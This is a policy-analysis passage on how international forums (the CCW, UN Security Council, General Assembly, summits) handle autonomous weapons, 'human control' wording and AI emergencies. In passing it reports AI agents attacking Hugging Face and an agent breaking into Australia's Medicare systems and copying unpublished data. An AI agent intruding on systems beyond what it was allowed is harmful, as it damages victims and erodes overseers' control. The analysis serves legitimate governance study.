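A small calculation shows why consensus is so hard to reach among 128 states, even when almost nobody minds the text. Suppose that each state objects with probability *p*, independently of the others. The text passes only if none of them objects, and the probability of that is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 128 times:

P(text passes) = (1 − *p*)^128

Under consensus, the text passes 28% of the time if each state's chance of objecting, *p*, is 1%, and 88% of the time if *p* is 0.1%. Even at 1%, an average of only 1.28 states would object, so the text would almost certainly pass a majority vote.

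Real states depart from these assumptions in two ways, one of which lowers the chance that a text passes while the other raises it. First, some governments are far more likely to object than others. Suppose the average stays at 1%, but four military powers each object with probability 32% and the other 124 states never object. If the four decide separately, the text passes 21% of the time, which is less often than before. Second, governments watch each other. An ally's objection can encourage a second one or make it unnecessary, and few governments like to be the only one holding out. If the four powers always either all object or all stay silent, the text passes 68% of the time.

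The paragraphs of a text also depend on each other. Under the rule that nothing is agreed until everything is, a state can withhold agreement to a paragraph it finds harmless in order to win a concession on another. The chair also asks around to find out who will object and changes the draft, rather than putting it to the meeting once and counting objections.

The calculation shows why a chair might delete disputed paragraphs. A deletion that lowers each state's chance of objecting from 1% to 0.1% triples the text's chance of passing, so a chair has reason to cut even a paragraph that nearly everyone wants if one or two governments dislike it. In September 2026, according to Human Rights Watch (2026), Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The group removed references to the design and development of weapons, to ethics,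 and to whether a system is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. It also narrowed the text from international law as a whole to international humanitarian law. Stop Killer Robots recounts that at an earlier session, under a chair named Damico, a new draft without the sections on prohibitions and regulations appeared less than an hour before the end. Belgium warned the group in 2026 against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree", according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation.

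States that want a strong text can object to a weak one but rarely do. Meyer told journalists during the last night in Geneva that "we cannot leave the table with empty hands". A government that prefers a weak agreement to none will give way to a government that is content with none, and both sides know this before the talks begin.

In an emergency the figures would probably be worse. Delegates usually act on instructions from their capitals, and a text drafted overnight would reach many of them before any instructions did. A cautious diplomat without instructions asks for more time, which under consensus has the same effect as an objection.

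### Ways round the forum

Governments blocked by an objection in Geneva can go to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions and Belarus, North Korea and Russia voting against. The resolution led to the Assembly's first meeting on the subject, in May 2025, which officials from 96 countries attended. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) counted more than 120 countries in favour of negotiating a treaty by then, up from the organisation's count of 40 in 2021. On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, called on the CCW's parties to start negotiating an instrument. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, and the United States and Israel joined the three opponents of 2024.

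These votes show fairly precisely where governments stand and make it harder to claim that opinion is divided, but the resolutions are only recommendations. The October resolution also sent the question back to the CCW, where three weeks later the five opponents mattered more than the 163 supporters. Because the CCW has only 128 parties, at least 35 of the states that voted for negotiations could not help decide on them in Geneva.

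The convention offers a partial way around the need for consensus. Under Article 8, a majority of the parties, now 65, can require the UN to convene a conference on a new protocol. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) reminded governments that they had this option if they could not agree on a mandate. A single objector could not prevent the conference from opening but might still prevent an agreement, because Article 8 says that the parties adopt a protocol in the same manner as the convention, which they adopted by consensus.

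The third possibility is to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. In 1996 a CCW review conference tightened the rules on landmines but did not ban them. That October Canada invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a ban. Negotiators finished the text in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote, and 122 states signed it in December. States later took the same route with cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. The CCW's review conference of November 2006 could not agree to negotiate a treaty on them, so Norway started a separate process in February 2007, and 107 states adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008. Each process took about fifteen months. Human Rights Watch has recommended this route for autonomous weapons since 2021, and Infocom reports that some observers and former military officials now want states to prepare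 for it.

Critics usually reply that such treaties leave out the states that matter most. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel have joined neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty. 日本時事新聞 applies the argument to Japan, which would be bound by a treaty of this kind while North Korea, Russia and probably China would not. Supporters answer that a ban can make a weapon disreputable even among governments that never signed it. This argument has some merit, but recent events have weakened it. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and antipersonnel mines in 2024, and several European countries have withdrawn from the landmine treaty because they feel threatened by Russia. Autonomy would also be harder to ban than mines because it is largely software, and an inspector may not be able to tell from the outside whether a drone has it.

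However, the reply also counts against the CCW. A CCW protocol binds only the states that join it, so Russia could have let one through and then stayed out. Its resistance suggests that it expected a protocol to affect it anyway, perhaps through the stigma that supporters expect a ban to create. The CCW can also produce law when the main military powers don't strongly object. In 1995 it banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them in war, and 111 states had joined that protocol by May 2026. Antena 3's claim that the CCW has adopted no new law regulating weapons in 30 years is true only if one excludes a 2003 protocol on clearing unexploded munitions.

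### If an autonomous weapon set off a crisis next week

Suppose that next week an autonomous naval drone sinks another country's patrol ship, and the government that launched it says it gave no order to attack. The CCW's next scheduled session on autonomous weapons opens on 1 March 2027, and the parties' next annual meeting is on 10 November. The new mandate covers drafting an instrument. It includes no requirement to report incidents and provides no inspectors to examine the drone. The convention's secretariat is about to gain one full-time employee. If the parties tried to meet early, the government that launched the drone could object to the agenda, as Russia did in November over a much smaller matter.

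The diplomats could do more than the institution. Many of those who spent that Friday night on the staircase are stationed in Geneva permanently and know each other. The chair could bring some of them together informally within a day or two, without an agenda that anyone could block. They could not decide anything, but they could pass messages and find out what each government was worried about.

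They would also have the September elements, which the Seventh Review Conference endorsed without any party formally objecting. Other governments could use these to ask the drone's owner who was in command of it, what limits the commander had set on its targets, area and mission length, and whether anyone could have switched it off and had tried to. The owner would not have to answer, but it would find it harder to blame the machine alone if it was one of the parties that have accepted since 2019 that responsibility cannot pass to a machine.

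## The phrase "human control": shared terms and political signals

Defenders of slow forums often argue that years of talks give governments a common vocabulary for emergencies. The phrase "human control" is a good test of this claim because governments have used versions of it in Geneva, at summits on military AI and after meetings between American and Chinese presidents, changing the wording almost every time.

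| Date | Statement | Key words | Who stood behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | CCW guiding principles | "Human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained" | All CCW parties |
| September 2024 | Seoul summit on military AI | "human control and involvement" in nuclear decisions | About 60 states, including the United States but not China |
| November 2024 | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Both presidents |
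| December 2025 | GGE draft | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Nobody yet |
| September 2026 | GGE elements | "control" and "human judgment", as Türkiye described them | All CCW parties |
| 19 November 2026 | Xi, in the Chinese account of his meeting with Donald Trump | AI "always remains under human control" | China |
| 20 November 2026 | US Treasury secretary, on the same meeting | "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" | One American minister |

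### How the wording developed in Geneva

The 2019 principles call for human responsibility and "a responsible chain of human command and control", but they do not require human control of the weapon itself. Control has to exist while the weapon is operating, whereas a government can meet a duty of responsibility afterwards by putting a commander on trial, even if nobody could have stopped the weapon.

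Article 36, a British group that campaigns for limits on weapons, began promoting the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. A 2012 US Defense Department directive instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The American formula allows more autonomy, because a commander can exercise judgment before a launch and then leave the weapon alone. The GGE's drafts seem to combine the two. Digital Watch notes that the November 2024 draft treated human control and judgement as essential. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) applied the adjective "context-appropriate" to both terms.

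Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a background paper from the chair on the combined phrase. Delegates were still arguing about its meaning in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). As the group finished its work a year later, Human Rights Watch (2026) asked it to attach "human" to "control" as well as to "judgment". On its own, "control" could include control by software.

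Türkiye did not block the final report's wording on control, but it then put its own reading on record. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate said that the references "to control and human judgment" set no new legal standard and did not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use.

China had given "human control" its own meaning in a 2022 paper for the GGE. It described acceptable autonomous weapons as ones that may be highly autonomous but are always under human control. This meant, among other things, that a person could suspend them at any time, which many campaigners would not consider human control.

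### The summits on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). As at the general AI summits, governments choose whether to endorse a text. At the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call for responsible use. In Seoul in September 2024, a similar number endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action", but China did not.

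At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the text. The United States and China both declined. The text's 20 principles included human responsibility for weapons that use AI and clear chains of command. This is close to what both countries had accepted in Geneva in 2019, so they probably objected to something other than the idea of responsibility. Some delegates blamed the low number of endorsements on strained relations between the United States and its European allies.

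Without a consensus rule, the summits could produce fuller texts more quickly, but the two countries with the most advanced military AI stayed out of the latest one.

### Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons

The nuclear version of the phrase has a clearer history. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. The United States included this commitment in the first version of its declaration on military AI in February 2023, but removed it from the revised version that November. It reappeared in the Seoul blueprint.

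Two months after China declined to endorse that blueprint, Xi accepted a shorter version when he met Biden in Lima on 16 November 2024. The two leaders affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included the commitment in their accounts of the meeting. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI powered nukes* (2024) calls it the first such agreement between them and reports that China had resisted any nuclear arms talks for months.

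The Lima wording covers less than the Seoul wording, which also applies to "informing" a decision. Informing includes the work of early-warning systems that detect incoming missiles. Under the Lima statement, a human must decide whether to launch, but could rely entirely on an AI system's false alarm. The GGE also deserves little credit for the words, which came from the nuclear policy of three Western governments.

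### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The claim that they reached an understanding on military AI comes from Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who told CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that he counted this among the main achievements of the trip.

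Bessent described the agreement in three inconsistent ways during the interview. He began with "any military decisions", which would include choosing which lorry to repair first. He then said that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. The last version covers only the start of an operation. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", because an officer who takes two seconds to approve a computer's recommendation is involved.

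The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi told Trump the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention military decisions, and it presents the statement as Xi's proposal, not a joint agreement. Xi had used almost the same words at the White House on 24 September, according to Financial Express' *Trump calls for balanced trade; Xi urges fair treatment for Chinese firms*.

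VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement Bessent described. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the agreement would work. Bessent may still be right, since presidents do agree on things in conversation and Beijing may have had reasons to leave this one out. But an American official who quoted him during a crisis would be quoting a television interview, whereas the Lima sentence is in both governments' records.

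### How a shared term could help

Suppose American satellites show a Chinese missile unit preparing to fire, and Washington suspects that a faulty AI system set off the alert. An American official could ask over a crisis line whether the decision to launch was still under human control. Both governments have used the phrase "human control" since 2024, so the question would need little explanation, and the answer "no" would plainly mean that an understanding between them had been broken. Without a common phrase, the official might have to use the first call to explain the concern.

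The phrase "human control" would help less with the naval drone that sinks a patrol ship. The government that owns the drone could say that a human was involved because an officer launched it. Under China's 2022 interpretation, it could add that the officer could have recalled the drone at any time. The other government might reply that no human chose the patrol ship as a target. Both governments would be using the phrase correctly without learning whether the sinking was an accident.

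An officer on duty could usually answer "Who decided to launch a nuclear weapon?" from the information at hand. But the officer could not answer yes or no to "Was the AI under human control?" unless the governments had already agreed on what the human must know and be able to stop. American and Chinese experts have worked on a joint glossary of AI terms partly for this reason.

### What a public statement signals

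Governments also use such phrases to show what they intend. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), distinguishes two ways to make such statements believable. A government *ties its hands* when it arranges to suffer later only if it breaks its word, for example by making a public promise that voters would punish it for abandoning. A government *sinks costs* when it spends money at the outset that it cannot recover whatever it does next, for example by moving an army to a border. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, but they also run a higher risk of war because they find it harder to back down.

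A statement that is cheap to make and cheap to break is weak evidence, because an insincere government would make it too. Let *p* be the probability that a government is sincere, as judged before it speaks, and let *q* be the probability that an insincere government would make the same statement. If sincere governments always make it, then:

P(sincere, given the statement) = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

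Suppose the prior probability *p* that a government is sincere is 50%, and that every sincere government would make the statement. If 90% of insincere governments would make it too, hearing it raises the probability of sincerity only to 53%. If insincere governments had enough to lose that only 20% of them would make it, the probability would rise to 83%. These figures are invented, but they show why a listener should ask which governments would have refused to make the statement.

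On this measure, the Shenzhen understanding is a weak signal, because Trump and Xi signed nothing that their own officials or voters could hold them to. A promise also binds a leader only if somebody can see it being broken, which is difficult with military AI. Satellite images can show how many tanks a country has, but not whether an officer weighed a decision or simply approved what the software proposed.

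Trump's other remarks made the signal harder to read. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows the two presidents taking different positions on the day they met. The next day Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", and he also said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). A president can consistently oppose global rules and favour a deal with one rival, but an official in Beijing would have to guess that Trump meant this.

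Frudd also mentions two bills that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June 2026 to preserve human accountability and judgment in the American military. Such a law would tie the government's hands more firmly, because a commander who ignored it would be breaking American law. Congress has not passed either bill. A government could also sink costs by paying for larger command staffs and accepting slower decisions, but publicly known military plans suggest the opposite. Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents. Neither plan breaks the understanding, since a human could still approve every major operation. But a military planner would reasonably give these programmes more weight than an interview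 on CNBC.

### One dialogue with two names

In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for incidents. Their governments announced this in almost identical sentences but used different names for the technology. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), reprinted in part in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents".

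According to the White House, the two leaders also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese list of eight results does not mention this agreement, and Xi continued to say "AI" in Shenzhen. If the White House account is accurate, the two governments did not keep to the agreed term even when announcing the agreement.

This counts against the idea that a shared vocabulary grows naturally out of talks, though the practical harm is probably small because officials on both sides know that the two names refer to the same dialogue. The term "SI" still carries some risk of confusion, since researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any human. VOA's own article applies "SI" to present-day military systems and then quotes a Meta executive, Alexandr Wang, on a superintelligence "1000x smarter" than people. Someone who received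 a hurried message about an "SI incident" could easily think it was worse than it was.

Both governments used the word "incident" and neither defined it. This is a bigger problem than a difference in names, which is visible in the text, because nobody may notice a difference in meaning until an emergency. Berkowitz (2026) observes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. If an American company's agent copied unpublished statistics from a Chinese health ministry, as one did in Australia, an official in Washington could decide in good faith that this was not an incident. An official in Beijing who found the intrusion later could conclude, also in good faith, that Washington had hidden it.

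### Agreement that leaves the meaning open

The GGE's history supports the objection that consensus texts often secure agreement on wording by leaving its meaning open. Delegates could all accept "context-appropriate" because each could decide what was appropriate in a given context. If the chair had insisted on a definition, Türkiye or another government would probably have objected, and the group would have had no text.

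Diplomats usually reply that a vague text keeps the talks going until governments are ready to be precise. The November mandate gives this some support. It passed with the vague verb "develop" and gave governments two more years, which they might not have had with a clearer mandate or none. Thöni, the conference president, said those years would clarify which weapons international humanitarian law allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate, according to Yeni Şafak. The UN's Nakamitsu urged governments to use the time to write "the strongest possible" instrument, Anews reports.

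The reply is convincing for negotiations, where officials can clear up a misunderstanding at another meeting. It is much less convincing for an emergency, when they have to apply the words to an event within hours and have no time to settle what they mean. Governments could reasonably leave the legal form of an instrument open while defining "incident" and "human control" precisely enough for a duty officer to use. So far they have tended to leave both the legal form and the definitions open.

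### Whether the phrase has changed what anyone does

The clearest changes in conduct come from national rules. The American directive of 2012 requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before the military develops them and again before it fields them. This turned a phrase about human judgment into a procedure that can stop a weapon, but it did so two years before the Geneva talks began. In October 2024, GZERO Media notes, the Biden administration forbade the use of AI to get around existing procedures for launching nuclear weapons. The Lima statement cannot have caused that rule, because Biden and Xi met a month later.

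The Lima statement marked a change in what the Chinese government was willing to say. It is not publicly known whether the statement changed how China runs its nuclear forces. The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development* found that little further cooperation on AI had followed by May 2026.

Most of the other statements about human control repeat earlier ones. Xi's line in November repeated what he said in September. The principles endorsed in A Coruña largely restated earlier ones, and fewer governments backed them. Bessent's version would extend the idea from nuclear weapons to all major military action, which would be a real advance if China confirmed it. Repetition has some value, since an official who has heard a phrase many times will recognise it on a bad telephone line. But there is no public record of a government using "human control" during a crisis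 to ask what had happened, or changing an order because of the answer.

Liao told VOA that governments still lack concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or widen a war, and said, "We should do this homework before paying a terrible price." American and Chinese officers could start with the patrol ship case, separately writing down whether the drone had been under human control and then comparing their answers.

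## The UN Security Council and General Assembly on AI

Unlike the CCW, the UN Security Council can meet even if one of its members objects. It has held formal meetings on AI since 2023, but they are not known to have produced a resolution on the subject.

### What the Council can do within hours

Each of the fifteen members must keep a representative in New York at all times so that the Council can meet at short notice. Any member can ask for a meeting, a state outside the Council can bring a dispute to it, and the secretary-general can raise a threat to peace on his own initiative. If a member objects, the Council can vote on whether to meet, and the veto does not apply because the question is procedural. In January 2022 Russia tried to stop a meeting about its troops on Ukraine's border and lost by ten votes to two.

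| Step | Who must agree | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a meeting | Nine members if someone objects; no veto | Debate |
| Resolution on a matter of substance | Nine members, with no permanent member against | Can bind all UN members |
| Presidential statement | All fifteen members | Official document, but not binding |
| Press statement | All fifteen members | Shows a common view, with no official standing |
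| Calling an emergency session of the General Assembly | Nine members; no veto | The Assembly can meet within 24 hours |

Latvia, an elected member, can block a Security Council statement as easily as the United States can. The Council can still issue statements quickly, because diplomats often circulate a draft and treat it as agreed if nobody objects by a deadline.

The Council can also make law quickly when its permanent members agree. It condemned the attacks of 11 September 2001 the next day, and on 28 September it ordered every state to criminalise the funding of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets. That kind of agreement is now harder to reach. The September edition of Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports that members were negotiating their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, and that the talks over its language on technology were tense.

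The Council's legal powers are probably wide enough for an AI emergency. The independent research organisation Security Council Report explains in *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) that the UN Charter defines threats by their effects and does not mention particular technologies. The Council has treated an Ebola outbreak as a threat to peace. Article 41 also lets it order states to interrupt "means of communication", which some lawyers take to include digital networks. On that reading, the Council could order a government to disconnect a data centre from which AI agents were attacking hospitals abroad.

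But the order would go to a government, which would still have to make the company obey. Most of the leading AI developers are American or Chinese, so that government would probably have a veto.

### The General Assembly's emergency session

The war in Ukraine shows how fast the UN can move after a veto. On 23 February 2022, Ukraine asked for an urgent Council meeting. The Council met that evening, and President Vladimir Putin announced the invasion during the meeting. On 25 February, Russia vetoed a resolution demanding that it withdraw. Eleven members voted for the resolution, and China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained.

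Under the General Assembly's 1950 "Uniting for Peace" resolution, if disagreement among the permanent members keeps the Council from acting on a threat to peace, the Assembly can meet in an emergency special session within 24 hours. Either nine members of the Council or a majority of all UN members can call the session. On 27 February eleven Council members voted to call one. Russia voted against, but it could not veto a procedural decision. The Council had last used this power in 1982.

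The Assembly opened its session on 28 February and heard speeches for more than two days. On 2 March, five days after the veto, it voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to demand that Russia withdraw its forces immediately.

The resolution was a recommendation, despite the word "demands", and Russia ignored it. An emergency session can recommend that states act together, even with military force, but it cannot oblige them to. It does have power over the UN's own affairs, and on 7 April the same session suspended Russia from the Human Rights Council by 93 votes to 24. In an AI emergency the Assembly could ask the secretary-general for an investigation or its scientific panel for an assessment, but it could not make a government admit investigators or switch off a system.

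Five days was fast for 193 states. It helped that everyone could see the invasion and knew who had ordered it, and that Western governments had been warning of it for months. If the Assembly had followed the same timetable from the first day of the attack on Hugging Face, it would have voted on 17 July, four days after the attack ended and three days before anyone knew whose agents had carried it out.

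In April 2022 the Assembly decided to debate any veto within ten working days. The debate puts pressure on the permanent members to explain themselves, but it comes too late to affect an emergency that lasts hours or days.

### Which incidents reach the Council

Governments often write to the Council about cyberattacks, but Security Council Report finds that they have generally not asked it to meet about them. In September 2022, for example, Albania told the Council that it had broken off relations with Iran over a cyberattack on Albanian government systems, which Iran denied carrying out. The letters tend to describe an attack as serious and destabilising without calling it a use of force or a threat to the peace, the terms that would most directly open the way to enforcement or self-defence.

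Georgia came closer to getting a hearing. In October 2019 a large cyberattack hit its government, courts, news media and companies. Georgia wrote to the Council on 21 February 2020 and then spoke informally to some of the members. They considered an open meeting but settled on a closed discussion under the agenda item "any other business". It took place on 5 March, more than four months after the attack, and had no formal outcome. Afterwards Estonia, Britain and the United States told the press that Russian military intelligence was responsible, and Russia rejected the charge.

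In September 2024 pagers and other devices exploded across Lebanon, killing dozens of people and injuring thousands. Lebanon described this to the Council as a large-scale cyberattack, and the Council held a formal meeting three days after the first explosions. The difference between these three days and the four months for the attack on Georgia probably has more to do with the casualties than with any rule. Diplomats are likely to respond just as slowly to an AI incident that has not yet hurt anyone, even if the incident is about to become much worse.

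### The Council's meetings on AI

Members have met repeatedly to discuss AI in general.

| Date | Convened by | Type of meeting | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | United Kingdom | Formal | Opportunities and risks of AI |
| December 2023 | Albania and the United Arab Emirates | Informal | Hate speech and disinformation |
| 19 December 2024 | United States | Formal | AI and international security |
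| 4 April 2025 | Greece, France, South Korea and others | Informal | Safe and trustworthy AI |
| 24 September 2025 | South Korea | Formal, open to other states | AI and international security |
| 23 September 2026 | France | Formal | Safety risks of increasingly capable AI |
| 24 November 2026 | Latvia | Formal, open to other states | Resolving conflicts amid rapid technological change |

The state holding the Council's rotating presidency that month convened each formal meeting in the table, so the dates depended on the calendar of presidencies rather than on what AI systems were doing. Technology has no permanent place on the Council's agenda, so the Council discusses it when a member wants to. At the informal meetings, called Arria-formula meetings after a Venezuelan ambassador, members can question outside experts but cannot take decisions.

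The first meeting, in 2023, was mostly about principles. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, asked governments to develop ways of testing AI systems, saying that the few companies leading the field could not be trusted to guarantee safety (Lederer, 2023, *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted*). According to Arab News, China warned that AI must not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people.

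In October 2024 the Council adopted a presidential statement, drafted by Switzerland, which recognised that scientific and technological developments deserved more systematic attention. All five permanent members had to accept it. Switzerland and others also wanted the secretary-general to supply regular analysis, but they did not succeed. Russia has continued to question how AI as a general subject relates to the Council's mandate.

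### 23 September 2026

France called the 2026 meeting during the General Assembly's high-level week, when many ministers were already in New York. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Security Council Report for the claim that the Council had never met specifically about the safety of increasingly capable AI. The speakers included the chief executives of OpenAI and Hugging Face, the companies on either side of the July attack.

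Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the most concrete proposals. dpa-AFX (2026) reports that he suggested "narrow" agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also wanted common standards for testing models and, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026), international mechanisms for reporting serious safety incidents.

The weapons ban would be the easiest to agree on because a 1972 treaty already bans states from developing biological weapons, but it might also change the least for the same reason. A duty to report would be newer and would have mattered more in 2026, when OpenAI waited weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare break-in. Amodei's company would have to report too, but if the rule applied to every developer, it wouldn't be the only one disclosing incidents.

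Clément Delangue of Hugging Face likewise asked for stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents. He warned against "fear-based narratives" and saw a bigger danger in only a few companies and countries having powerful AI. According to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, he said his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself because comparable American tools were more restricted. That is a practical argument against emergency measures that would cut off access to foreign models, since victims may need those models to defend themselves.

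OpenAI's Sam Altman said that the most important decisions could not be left to "labs in San Francisco alone" and called for international cooperation, but press accounts of his speech mention no specific mechanism for it. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, went further, calling for governments to license the most advanced AI. Stanciuc reports that Bengio also rejected the companies' claim that they would slow down if they were not trapped in a race, and said that they can slow down.

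The governments disagreed about what the UN should do:

- **The United States** opposed a global regulator. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, said that bodies like the Council should share best practices and help states to build their own expertise.
- **China**'s ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cooperation across borders.
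- **France**'s foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wanted states to write common rules within the UN and set up a global system of governance.
- **Britain**'s foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, asked for transparency from companies and better preparation for AI accidents. He promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.
- **Russia**'s deputy ambassador said that each state should decide its own controls and that international talks must be among governments and based on consensus, as reported by 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*.

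China's emergency mechanisms, Britain's preparations and Amodei's incident reports could in principle be combined, and nothing in Kratsios's remarks rules out a voluntary version. Fu's proposal is hard to judge because accounts of the speech do not explain who would respond to an emergency or with what authority. Russia's conditions would cause the most difficulty, since requiring consensus would make talks easy to block, and limiting them to governments would exclude the companies that held the evidence in both 2026 break-ins.

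The meeting produced no international agreement, according to RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*. Press accounts mention no draft resolution or statement, so the Council may not have tried to adopt anything.

By the Council's September meeting, 72 days had passed since the attack on Hugging Face ended and 64 since OpenAI publicly admitted its role. It is unclear whether any state had asked for an emergency meeting before then. Accounts of the September meeting mention no such request, and one would have been unusual given how governments have handled cyberattacks. States also had less reason to ask because the attack was over before anyone outside Hugging Face knew about it, and both companies were American. The Medicare break-in did involve a foreign government, but Albanese disclosed it to reporters in New York on the day the Council met, so members had little chance to prepare.

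### An expert group and another debate

In March 2026, Security Council Report recommended that the Council set up an informal expert group on technology. Greece and Latvia did so, and the group first met on 18 November, according to the November edition of Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). The group could be useful in an emergency if its members already know whom to call for technical advice. But it was created to monitor technology and has no known power to act on its own.

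Latvia's ambassador, Sanita Pavluta-Deslandes, said that the Council did not intend to write global rules for AI and that this remained the Assembly's task, according to Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*. This division makes sense because most states would not accept permanent rules written by fifteen governments, five of which can exempt themselves with a veto. It also leaves the Council free to deal with particular emergencies, which the Assembly is less able to do.

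At the debate on 24 November, Guterres warned that a fabricated voice or video could derail a peace process, according to Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons*. Such a forgery could also cause an emergency for the Council, since ambassadors might have to decide within hours whether a recording of a general was genuine.

### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

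The General Assembly's two AI bodies work on a yearly cycle. The scientific panel, which first convened in February 2026, assesses existing evidence on AI's capabilities, risks and benefits. No more than two of its members may share a nationality or an employer, and it has one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. These rules are meant to make it harder to dismiss the panel as speaking for one government or company.

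The panel published its first findings just before the attack on Hugging Face and about a week before the Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva in July. The Stack (2026) reports that the panel avoided recommending particular policies but warned that without independent testing, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". The panel was especially concerned about AI agents, which act so fast and in such numbers that human supervision can become a formality.

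About 4,000 delegates discussed the panel's findings at the first Dialogue. The next will take place in May 2027, and according to The Stack, there are signs that UN leaders want governments to start considering a treaty there. Anja Kaspersen of the engineering association IEEE, who took part in Geneva that week, called the prospects of a treaty before then "difficult", Stokel-Walker reports.

Neither body has a known role in an emergency. The panel reports once a year and the conference meets every year or so, which is too infrequent to explain an incident that began this morning or coordinate the response. The panel's members could still help informally. Bengio's appearance in September shows that the Council can invite one of them to speak, and it could presumably do so at a day's notice. However, an invited member would know only what companies and governments chose to share.

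### Speed and legitimacy

Critics think the UN's methods are too slow for AI. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, wrote after the 2025 debate that many of them date from "an era of telegrams". AEI has similar doubts and adds that the panel and the Dialogue depend on money from member states, above all the United States, which has been reviewing its support for international organisations.

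The Ukraine case suggests that the criticism needs refining, because the UN met quickly enough but could not make a permanent member stop its invasion. The Council was already in session when the invasion began, and the Assembly voted within a week. In July 2026, a faster UN would also have lacked the basic facts. In an AI emergency, earlier warnings from companies and an understanding between Washington and Beijing would therefore achieve more than calling meetings at shorter notice.

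Defenders of the UN usually reply that it offers legitimacy. At the Geneva Dialogue, Guterres celebrated that, in his words, every country had a seat at the table for the first time. AEI itself cites a finding that 118 countries belong to none of the significant international initiatives on AI. Those countries run hospitals and banks on foreign AI systems and would suffer if those failed. In an emergency, somebody might have to ask them to disconnect a major provider, at considerable cost. Many would be more willing to do it for the UN than for the United States, particularly if the provider was American.

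But the UN tends to confer legitimacy after governments have made their first decisions. Western governments had frozen much of Russia's central bank reserves by 28 February 2022, two days before the Assembly voted. The 141 votes then made it harder for Russia to claim that only the West objected. In an AI emergency, the company and the governments with authority over it would probably also act first, and the UN would later influence whether other states accepted what they had done.

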